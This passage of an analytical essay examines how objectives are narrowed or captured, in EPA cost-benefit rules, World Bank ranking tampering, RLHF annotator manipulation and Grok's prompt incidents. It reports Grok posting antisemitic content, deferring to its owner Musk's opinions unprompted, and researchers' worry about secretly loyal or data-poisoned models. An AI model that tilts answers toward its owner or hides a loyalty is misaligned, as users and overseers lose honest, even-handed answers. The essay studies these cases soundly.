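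The EPA said it made the change because its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. It said it would continue to estimate emissions and consider health, and would return to money values once it had enough confidence in the models. The concern has some merit. The estimates rely on how risk changes at low levels of pollution, which is hard to measure. Analysts also often use an average benefit per ton of pollution, though a ton does far more harm upwind of a city than in a desert.

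Critics accept that the figures are uncertain but deny that this justifies leaving them out. Richard Revesz, a law professor who led the White House office that reviews regulations under President Biden, argued that an agency counting only costs could not justify any rule to protect public health. The usual response to false precision is to publish a range. If the rule in the example might prevent one to six deaths, its net benefit lies between a loss of $10 million and a gain of $40 million. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than the $20 million loss that results from counting only costs.

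Benefits have sometimes exceeded costs by so much that the estimates hardly need to be precise. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it put the health benefits at up to about $46 billion in 2032 and the costs at about $0.6 billion. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the true benefits would still have been more than seven times the costs.

The omission may not have decided the turbine rule. The final limits were weaker for many turbines than those the agency had proposed in 2024, but the Clean Air Act requires the agency to base such limits on the best proven methods of control, taking cost into account, and doesn't require their benefits to exceed their costs. The omission matters more as a precedent, because repeating it would make every future rule on these pollutants appear to have only costs.

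In 2008, a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected similar reasoning in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. The government had given no value to reducing carbon dioxide when it set fuel-economy standards for light trucks, because estimates varied so widely. The judges replied that the value was "certainly not zero". That decision would not bind the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to national air-pollution rules. The cases also differ because the fuel-economy law required the government to weigh several factors when it chose the standard.

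Many companies gain from the omission, so it is less specific than the transition rules that Congress wrote for one taxpayer. An elected administration may also put a lower value on preventing deaths, provided it states the number and defends it. An agency acting on honest doubts, rather than to favour polluters, would hold its cost estimates to the same standard, since companies have reason to exaggerate them. It would also consult its own scientists first, and set out which problems in the models it meant to solve and by when. Internal records could show whether the agency did these things, or whether it decided to weaken the rules and then looked for a reason.

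### What a strong optimiser does to whatever is missing

Unlike a committee, an automated optimiser cannot take into account a harm that its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a world in which people value attributes such as income, health and clean air, but the objective includes only some of them.

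Their main result needs four assumptions:

- people always prefer more of each attribute, and their welfare changes smoothly, without jumps
- more of any attribute uses up limited resources, so the attributes compete
- each attribute has a lowest possible level
- the optimiser keeps raising its score, and nobody stops it or corrects the objective.

If the world then settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If some clean air were left, for example, the optimiser could still raise its score by using it up and spending the freed resources on something in the objective, so the state would not be final. The same is true even if the objective covers 99 attributes out of 100.

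Suppose a region divides 10 units of resources between electricity, x, and clean air, y, and its welfare is √x + √y. The optimiser's score counts only electricity.

| Electricity | Clean air | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Welfare rises at first because the region started with too little electricity, so someone who checked halfway would conclude that the objective was working. The damage comes later, even though the score rises throughout.

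The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which it has no limit. That would happen here if welfare were ln x + ln y, because the logarithm falls without limit as clean air approaches zero. How much harm an omission can do depends on how bad it would be to run out of what was left out.

The EPA does not satisfy the fourth assumption. It is not trying to maximise company profits without limit, Congress sets minimum duties, and a later administration can restore the missing value. So the theorem does not imply that American air will become as dirty as possible, but it does show why an omission can benefit a polluter more than any bonus. If the objective omits the harm, an optimiser will allow any amount of it for the smallest gain, whereas a bonus has a size that opponents can attack as too large.

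The theorem doesn't depend on motive either. A drafter who honestly forgets clean air does the same damage as one whom a polluter has paid to leave it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that work whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. The optimiser can keep the omitted attributes close to their starting levels, or people can revise the objective at intervals as they notice what it is missing. But if a narrow interest can influence the revisions, it can keep the harm out of the objective.

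### Altering the figures: Doing Business

An objective can have sound terms and weights and still give the wrong answer if someone changes the data. From 2003, the World Bank published an annual index called Doing Business, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. By the end, it scored 190 economies from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and ranked them by their average score.

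Governments took the ranking seriously enough to set targets for their place in it. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. The Bank also sold advice on improving business rules to some of the governments it ranked.

In August 2020, the Bank suspended the index after staff reported irregularities. It published corrected ranks that December:

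| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Staff changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The changes added less than one point to its overall score, but they raised its rank by seven places because many countries had similar scores. The index averaged ten topics, so adding eight points to one topic would raise the overall score by 0.8. The irregularities in Azerbaijan's data, by contrast, made the country look worse than it was.

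The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. In September 2021, the firm's investigators reported that senior staff had come under pressure to improve China's position while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. They traced the pressure to aides of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, and her adviser Simeon Djankov. They also described changes to Saudi Arabia's data that helped it overtake Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank abolished the index when it released the report.

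Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the index when the China figures changed, said she had never pressed him to alter the data. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the investigation a hatchet job. The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and the investigators. In October 2021, it found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and it kept her in her post.

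This dispute is mostly about who was to blame. The Bank itself accepted that China's published rank was wrong. Nobody had changed the formula, but the altered data worked like a secret bonus for China, which had the same effect as capturing the objective. The Bank presented the index as a measurement, so the change could be defended only as an honest correction, not as a political choice. If the team had found a mistake in how it counted the steps to start a company, it should have looked for the same mistake in every country. Reviewing only China's answers, with the aim of improving its rank, would bias the result even if each new answer were defensible.

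An earlier dispute shows that it can be hard to tell manipulation from a change of method. Chile fell from 34th in the 2014 edition to 57th in the 2017 edition, under a left-wing president. In January 2018, Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile and suggested that politics might have affected the changes in method behind its fall, but he later said he had not meant to allege manipulation. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that Chile's rank would have been roughly stable if the Bank had kept one method. But the new methods applied to every country, and an outside audit found no sign that anyone had aimed them at Chile. Even an honest change of method can alter a ranking, so a publisher that makes one should also show the results under the old method.

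The deciding evidence in the China case would be a record of every change, showing its date, the reason for it and who requested it. The investigators had to reconstruct much of this from emails and interviews, which is partly why people could still disagree about Georgieva's role. An independent statistical office could have kept such a record, and it would not have been trying to raise capital from China.

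The World Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores the quality of regulation, the public services that support it, and how well both work in practice. The Bank publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations, and it does not combine the scores into an overall ranking. Without that ranking, a government can no longer gain seven places from a fraction of a point, but it can still benefit from a better score on a single topic.

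## Objectives learned from people: feedback, instructions and AI models

The World Bank could correct China's rank because Doing Business used a published formula, which anyone with the right data could apply. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok have no such formula. Their developers derive much of the objective from people's judgements of sample answers, and later add written instructions. A group can bias the result without anyone writing a specific term into a formula, by influencing who gives the judgements, what they report or what goes into the instructions.

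### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a separate "reward model" to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

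The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that they predict people's choices. The standard assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. In the last stage, training maximises the average of

r − βD

where D measures how far the model has moved from the version that entered this stage, and β sets how much that movement counts. The deduction discourages odd answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

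After training, the company writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that its software places before each conversation. The company can change the prompt in minutes, but changing what the model has learned takes more training.

### Whose judgements count

Suppose half of a chatbot's users choose a short answer over a long one in 80% of comparisons, and the other half do so in 30%. If both halves supply the same number of judgements, the short answer wins 55% of the time and the reward model scores it higher. If the users who prefer long answers supply 70% of the judgements, the short answer wins only 45% of the time and the reward model scores the long one higher, even though everybody has answered honestly in both cases.

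Companies often pay contractors to make the comparisons that AI models learn from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if those contractors are unrepresentative, the model will follow "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) argues that even an unweighted average, which counts everyone equally, reflects a judgement about how to distribute benefits. A government that fitted a welfare formula to citizens' choices would face the same problems.

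Companies also usually give these annotators written guidelines on what makes an answer good, so whoever writes the guidelines and hires the annotators has far more influence than any one annotator.

### Five groups and one exaggeration

Annotators can also misreport what they want. Suppose five groups of equal size disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be with medical advice. On an open-ended scale, their preferred values are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each group wants a result as close as possible to its own value. The developer can use either the average of the five reports or the median, which is the middle report when sorted. The table shows what happens when the group at 8 changes its report and the others report their true values.

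| Report from the group at 8 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 18 | 7 | 5 |
| 23 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the reports are averaged, a report of 18 moves the result from 5 to 7, and a report of 23 would give the group exactly what it wants. At 7, the group is 2 points closer to its preferred value, but the other four are a total of 6 points further from theirs. Those groups might exaggerate too. If the one that prefers 2 reported −8, the average would return to 5, but the reports would no longer reliably show what the groups wanted.

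Under the median, the group at 8 gains nothing by exaggerating, because 8 is already above the middle. It can move the result only by reporting a number below 5, which would move the result further from 8. But the median also ignores genuine strong preferences. If the group really wanted 18, the result would still be 5. A group can also manipulate the median if it can pass itself off as several groups. If the group at 8 registered three times, the reports would be 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and the median would rise to 6. The thousands of suspected bots in Optimism's contest suggest this is a practical worry.

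An annotator who only chooses between two answers cannot give an exaggerated score, but can still distort the reward model by choosing dishonestly. Suppose five annotators each compare three answers in every possible pair. Two of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other three prefer B to A and A to C. If they all answer honestly, B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none, so the reward model scores B highest. If the two who favour A falsely say that C is better than B, B drops to six wins and A, still with seven, scores highest.

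*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box" for this reason. When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the formula ranks them in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that is notoriously easy to manipulate. The annotators in the example never have to praise A dishonestly, so someone who checked only their judgements of A would find nothing wrong.

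### What truthfulness costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a training method that gives annotators no reason to lie. They call a method strategyproof if, for every annotator i and whatever the others report,

J_i(honest report) ≥ J_i(any other report)

J_i is the value of the resulting model to annotator i, judged by that annotator's true preferences. The two existing methods they examined fail this test. In a small example adapted from their proof, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A has 0.5 units of each quality, and answer B has 0.75 units of brevity and no sources. A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator claims to dislike sources as much as he likes brevity, the reported total for A falls to 0.5, and B wins. He gains 0.25 and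 the other annotator loses 0.5.

In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make one of these methods produce a model that is worth almost nothing to the group. The annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to accompany the answers he wants. That feature then works like the variables that Amazon's engineers reportedly used in place of profit.

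Guaranteeing honesty can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, or a fifth with five annotators. Their proof relies on a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Either can lead to low welfare, because the other annotators may want the opposite of what the favoured one wants, or both fixed options may be bad.

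This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary chatbot would lose. The median did better in the five-group example because the groups disagreed about a single number and each preferred results closer to its own, whereas the theorem allows any pattern of preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add assumptions and settle for a method that is almost strategyproof, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has three steps:

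- estimate from each annotator's choices how much that person values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error
- take the median value for each feature across annotators
- choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

An annotator may still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imprecise. The upper limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The upper limit on the loss of welfare has one part that shrinks as the number of annotators rises and another that grows. Going from 100 annotators to 400 would halve the first part, but each annotator would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

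The method assumes that annotators represent the public, that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons cover the full range of possible models. It also assumes that developers can adjust every feature independently, which seems doubtful for chatbots because a more detailed answer is usually longer. The developer must also know who made each judgement, so the method can't work on anonymous pooled data. The argument rests on proofs, and the main text reports no experiment.

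*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies other strategyproof rules. Under "voting by issues", people vote separately on each choice the model will face. A vote has no size, so nobody can exaggerate it. Under "random dictatorship", the developer follows the report of one randomly chosen participant. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is chosen. In the five-group example, this would give 5 on average, but the actual result could be 2 or 8. If preferences are again weighted sums of features, a single model can match the average effect of the draw, exactly or as closely as one likes.

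Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems (moral dilemmas about whom to save). These examples show how the rules treat a given set of preferences, but not whether people would misreport them. No experiment published so far seems to give real annotators a reason to lie and then test whether one of these methods still works.

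### Advertisers who bid to change an answer

Another way to discourage lying is to charge for influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for annotators, but advertisers are used to paying. The paper cites a 2024 proposal by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken for combining several parties' preferences truthfully in a language model's output, with online advertising as the application.

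A simplified auction shows how such a system could work. Suppose a user asks where to stay in Leeds, and the system picks the answer with the highest sum of helpfulness to the user and value to advertisers. A plain answer scores 10 for helpfulness. An answer that recommends a particular hotel scores 8, and the hotel bids 3 for it. The system picks the hotel's answer because its total is 11, compared with 10 for the plain answer.

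Many auctions of this kind charge a bidder the value that everyone else loses because of its bid, which here is 2. If the recommendation were worth only 1 to the hotel, bidding 3 would still win, but the hotel would pay 2 for something worth 1, so it does best to bid honestly. This improves on the case of Hanson's legislature, which could raise the weight on its road without paying anything.

But the user loses 2 and the company receives 2. The company also decides how much helpfulness counts. If it halved that weight, any bid above 1 would win, although the price would also fall to 1. The auction gives advertisers a reason to be honest, but it doesn't give the company that runs it one. Users could reasonably accept such a system if they knew about it, perhaps in return for a free service. But the system would be a case of capture if the company told them that it chose answers only for their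 benefit.

When OpenAI began testing advertisements in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in early 2026, it adopted a principle of "answer independence", under which ads do not affect what ChatGPT tells users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to accept money to influence answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* describes Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic, as ad-free.

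In October 2026, OpenAI explained how its system chooses ads. A language model interprets the conversation and selects candidate ads, which then go to auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). This process runs separately from the one that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). By then, the ad business had annualized revenue of $1 billion.

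If the description is accurate, advertisers' bids are not part of the objective used to produce the reply. Advertising could still influence replies indirectly, because it rewards the company for longer conversations and for conversations about things to buy. In Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a critic of the ads says, "Now OpenAI has something different to optimize for." A developer that trained its model to prolong conversations would be using conversation length as a proxy for advertising income, even if the advertising system were completely separate. There is no evidence here that OpenAI has done so.

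Outsiders may soon be able to test part of the promise. The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so from January OpenAI must publish a record of its ads, showing who placed each one, when it ran and whom it targeted (Infobae, *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes*, 2026). Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week and see whether it recommends a company more often once that company starts advertising. They would need to compare the company with similar ones that didn't advertise, because businesses often advertise new products that deserve more attention anyway.

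Outside research has begun, but *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads, not of whether ads change the answers.

### Instructions that changed Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, can reply to posts on X. In 2025, its instructions caused several public embarrassments.

The clearest case of favouritism was an instruction, found by users in February, that told Grok to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had made the change, according to TechYes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. He later said the employee had thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. The instruction fails all three tests for a suspect term: it benefited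 two named men, a concern about unreliable sources would have justified a general rule about such sources, and other politicians and business owners got no such protection.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI then confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to direct "a specific response on a political topic".

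xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised to publish its prompts, add checks and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. So the cause is fairly clear, but the motive is not.

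The cause of the July incident is harder to establish. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions saying that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also instructed Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased, according to Fortune (2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the line about political correctness that day.

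xAI later blamed different instructions. It said that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old ones, which stayed in place for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, picked out three. They told Grok to speak its mind without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same conversation. It removed the old code and published the new prompt.

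Outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiments, so they could not tell how much the published line had contributed. The evidence still suggests that badly chosen instructions were the cause, and it doesn't show that anyone wanted antisemitic posts. An instruction to be engaging suits a social network that benefits from attention, but the link to any particular interest group is much weaker than in the February case.

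### Deference that nobody had requested

Days after the antisemitic posts, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

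The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, free speech and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. The system prompt did not mention Musk's views and instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and that it looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model had tried to align itself with the company.

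The behaviour favoured Musk's views as surely as an instruction might have, but Grok had no equivalent of the multiplier that Twitter reportedly gave his posts. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and nothing he found contradicts that. xAI had no instruction to delete, so it added one telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This may have stopped the searches, but it would not have changed what the model had learned in training, so the tendency could return if someone removed the instruction or ran the model with a different prompt.

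In 2025, some researchers raised the more serious concern that a developer, an employee or a government could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or group. Such a model would behave normally in most conversations and help its hidden beneficiary when the stakes were high. Some evidence supports parts of this idea. Grok 4 deferred to its owner without being instructed to, though openly enough that users noticed within days. Kleine Buening and colleagues also cite research that found medical language models vulnerable to planted training data. It is conjecture that anyone has put a secretly loyal model into public use, or that such a loyalty would survive further training and testing. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful one would be hard to find.

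### What published instructions can reveal

Some companies publish the rules their models are meant to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents describe the intended behaviour in general, while a system prompt contains the instructions for a particular product. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published its prompts and that Anthropic published those for its own apps and logged the changes. Anthropic's published prompts left out descriptions of the tools the model could use, and did not cover businesses that access its models through their own software. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most advanced systems.

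Open favours are much easier to catch when companies publish the instructions and specifications for their models. If a company published a line like Grok's February instruction, any reader could object to it, and a dated history would show when it appeared. Critics can also use a published specification as a standard. If it promises even-handed answers about politics, a tester who finds a consistent tilt can show that the company has broken its promise, without having to prove who caused the tilt.

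Publishing prompts works only if the published text is the one in use. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts. But Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history never included the line about telling it like it is, which xAI blamed for the July posts. Staff updated the public copy by hand. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, which would prevent accidental omissions. An independent auditor would have to compare the public copy with the running system to rule out deliberate ones.

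Asking a chatbot for its prompt is an unreliable way to learn its instructions. When a user reported that an expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt, Willison first took this for secrecy, then learned that it might be a display fault. Even when the chatbot produced a prompt, he could not rule out that it had found another version's prompt online.

Even an accurate prompt would leave out most of the objective, including who compared the answers, what guidelines they followed and how the reward model scores a reply that flatters the company's owner. Models also do not reliably follow their instructions. Anyone who read Grok 4's prompt in July would have expected it to consult all sides, but it did not always do so. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their prompts and are still predicting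 the next word.

Behavioural tests can fill some of these gaps. A tester could describe the same business decision a hundred times, changing only the name of the company that made it, and see whether the model rates the decision more favourably when the company is its own developer. xAI could check Willison's explanation of the Musk searches by telling the same model that another company had built it and seeing whose opinions it looked up.

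## Rules and norms against overly specific terms

Testing a chatbot with different company names may show that it favours one of them, but someone still has to correct the bias. Hanson suggests two ways to protect his welfare formula from special interests. Courts could reject rigged definitions of welfare, just as they stop tax laws from singling out one person for higher taxes, and the public could come to see such definitions as scandalous.

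Under the rule as worded in the 2007 version of his paper, courts should strike down a change to the definition of welfare if it seems "too directly an attempt to implement specific policy" and the case for that policy rests on other outcomes that agencies could measure. The term for the road meets both conditions, because the case for the road rests on journey times, which agencies can measure. A court would tell the legislature to add a term for journey times instead, so that the road would be compared with every other way of shortening them.

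Asking whether a term is an attempt to implement one policy is a better test than asking whether it is narrow. A term for patients with a rare disease would probably pass, because the legislature values their health for its own sake. But the rule would miss some obvious ways around it. Legislators who wanted a coastal road could get it built by putting a large weight on lorry traffic in coastal counties, which is an outcome rather than a policy. They could also claim to value the road in itself. And a court might struggle to describe a higher weight on an ordinary term, such as exports, as an attempt to implement one policy, even if only one project stood to gain.

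### Burdens and favours

The comparison with tax law has a more basic weakness because American federal law protects people mainly against burdens. None of the main protections listed in *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* plainly forbids a gift to one company. The Constitution forbids Congress to single out a person for certain burdens, the courts have long held that a legislature cannot take A's property and give it to B, and someone whom officials have singled out can sometimes sue as a "class of one".

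Even the protection against burdens has limits. In 2012, Congress passed a law that made assets of Iran's central bank available to the plaintiffs in a single lawsuit, identified by docket number. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016 and called the assumption that legislation must apply generally "flawed".

Burdens are also more likely than favours to be challenged in court. A person singled out for a higher tax knows about it and has a strong reason to sue, while the many people who pay for a favour have little reason to sue and may have no right to. The taxpayers who challenged the transition rules of 1986 failed because they had no right to sue. Hanson's court would therefore need a rule that let some citizen, competitor or official challenge a favour.

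In a welfare formula, though, penalties and bonuses are interchangeable. A term worth 3 if a road exists and 0 if it doesn't ranks policies in the same order as a term worth 0 if the road exists and −3 if it doesn't, because the second version lowers every score by 3. A court ban on penalties alone would therefore have no effect, since legislators could rewrite any penalty as a bonus.

Long's *State Constitutional Prohibitions on Special Laws* describes an Arizona law that restricted how twelve towns could give up land. The law could be seen as a burden on those towns or a benefit to all the others, and the state's Supreme Court decided that the legislature had to justify it from both points of view.

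### State bans on special laws

Arizona's judges could consider favours because the state's constitution bans "special laws". Most state constitutions contain such a ban, which *Preserving the Virginia Constitution's Prohibition on Special Legislation* describes as "entirely foreign to the US Constitution". Zoldan's *Legislative Design and the Controllable Costs of Special Legislation* defines a special law as one that singles out an identifiable person for benefits or harms that don't apply to everyone else. Zoldan (2017) gives the example of a benefit that an official's widow receives because of her family connections and not for any service to the community.

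Some states, including Nebraska, combine a list of forbidden subjects for special laws with a general clause, according to Better Balance's *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints* (2017). Nebraska's legislature may not pass a special law to grant a divorce, change somebody's name or lay out a road, or on any other subject where a general law would do. Hanson's legislators could not order their road directly in Nebraska, but it is less clear whether they could put it in a formula.

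Voters adopted these bans after some expensive failures. Nearly 90% of the laws Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850 dealt with private matters, and one delegate to the state's constitutional convention complained that companies' agents could get almost anything through the legislature. Legislatures elsewhere, encouraged by the success of New York's Erie Canal, had put public money into other transport schemes. Many of these failed, and nine states defaulted on their debts. The first bans did not prevent a repeat after the Civil War, when railway promoters bribed legislators to invest public money in their companies. The states then wrote longer lists of forbidden subjects, including 35 in North Dakota's 1889 constitution.

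The effect of the bans is unclear. General laws replaced special ones over the following decades, but Mendenhall and Hall attribute the rise of general laws to industrialisation, so the change might have happened without the bans.

The first judges to enforce the limits often used them against the wrong laws. Long finds that several state courts struck down special laws between the 1890s and the 1920s, but were quick to use the bans against relief for the poor. In a related 1911 case, Hawaii's highest court blocked a payment to a man who had paid a fine after a wrongful conviction, calling the payment a gift, though the ruling rested on no particular clause. During the Great Depression, when states wanted to invest public money again, courts largely stopped enforcing the bans.

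### When a class has one member

By Long's count, at least 29 states now uphold a special law if it has some reasonable basis, or apply a similarly lax test. New York's highest court upheld tax benefits that went only to the Museum of Modern Art, reasoning that other institutions might someday qualify. Wisconsin's highest court upheld tax exemptions that helped a single professional sports team. The Illinois constitution expressly requires judges to decide whether a general law would have worked. Yet the state's supreme court upheld, in barely a paragraph, a law that shielded existing car dealerships, but no other kind of franchise, from new competitors.

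The road would easily pass such a test. It shortens some journeys, which is a reasonable purpose, and the judges would not ask whether it cost more than it saved.

Arizona has a stricter test, which *Gallardo v. State of Arizona* sets out in three parts. A law must have a rational link to a legitimate aim, it must cover every member of the relevant class, and the class must be "elastic", so that members can enter and leave. The law about the twelve towns failed the last part because it covered towns with fewer than 10,000 people in the 1980 census, in a county with more than 1.2 million. Towns that later grew or shrank could not leave or enter the class.

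An elasticity test, which requires that a provision apply to a class that can gain new members, would rule out a term for one named road and the tax rule for a company incorporated on 31 March 1983. But a bonus for any new road of 30 to 35 miles between a port and a small town would pass, even if nobody ever builds a second one. The test can also rule out fair provisions such as transition relief, which always has a closed class because only people who acted before the law changed can have relied on the old law.

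When a court finds an illegal favour, it can cancel the favour or extend it to everyone in the same position. Arkansas gave a tax advantage to filling stations in towns on the state line along the Mississippi, but not to those in towns on other border rivers. The state's supreme court could see no reason for the difference and cancelled the advantage. Long thinks cancellation is the right remedy for a law that serves only private gain, and the five-district example supports him. Extending three wasteful projects to all five districts would leave every district worse off than cancelling them.

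Long doubts that courts can ever apply the bans consistently, because no logical rule determines the relevant class. The museum, for example, could be classed with other museums, with charities or with landowners. A stated objective makes the class easier to identify. If the purpose of a term is shorter journeys, the class is everything that shortens journeys, and a court can ask whether the formula gives the same weight to a minute saved by one project as to a minute saved by another. Judges might find a welfare formula easier to police here than ordinary legislation.

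Ferguson (2025), in *Contesting State Capture*, is also more hopeful about ordinary legislation. He argues that state courts often do enforce constitutional limits on legislatures, and that they should look harder at laws that appear captured. Scholars who favour such review expect companies to lobby less if the laws they win may end up in court. Ferguson and Long disagree less than it seems, because Ferguson considers every kind of restraint on state legislatures and Long considers only one. But if Long is right about the 29 states, a constitutional ban on favours will work only where judges are already willing to question a legislature's reasons.

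Schutz (2013), in *State Constitutional Restrictions on Special Legislation as Structural Restraints*, traces the problem to courts treating bans on special legislation as an individual right to equal treatment. Schutz sees the bans as limits on the legislature. That reading would suit a welfare formula better, because a judge could ask whether the legislature had used the formula to order a project, without first having to find someone who had suffered discrimination.

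### Counting the beneficiaries

In 1996, Congress tried to identify favours in tax law by counting their beneficiaries. The Line Item Veto Act allowed the president to cancel single items in a law after signing it, including any "limited tax benefit". This generally meant a tax break with 100 or fewer beneficiaries in a year, or transition relief with 10 or fewer. The Act exempted tax breaks that treated everyone in an industry alike. It also counted companies under common control as one beneficiary, so that a company could not get past the limit by creating subsidiaries.

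Under the Line Item Veto Act, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation listed the limited tax benefits in each bill. It found 79 in a large tax law of 1997, and President Clinton cancelled two. One would have let owners of food-processing companies postpone tax when they sold out to farmers' cooperatives. A cooperative of Idaho potato growers, which had hoped to buy a processing plant, sued. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three because it let the president change a law without following the procedure in the Constitution.

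The ruling did not concern the count, so another law could use the same definition. The Act didn't last long enough to show whether it would discourage narrow tax breaks. But the president left 77 of the 79 alone, which suggests that he treated a low count as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of a favour.

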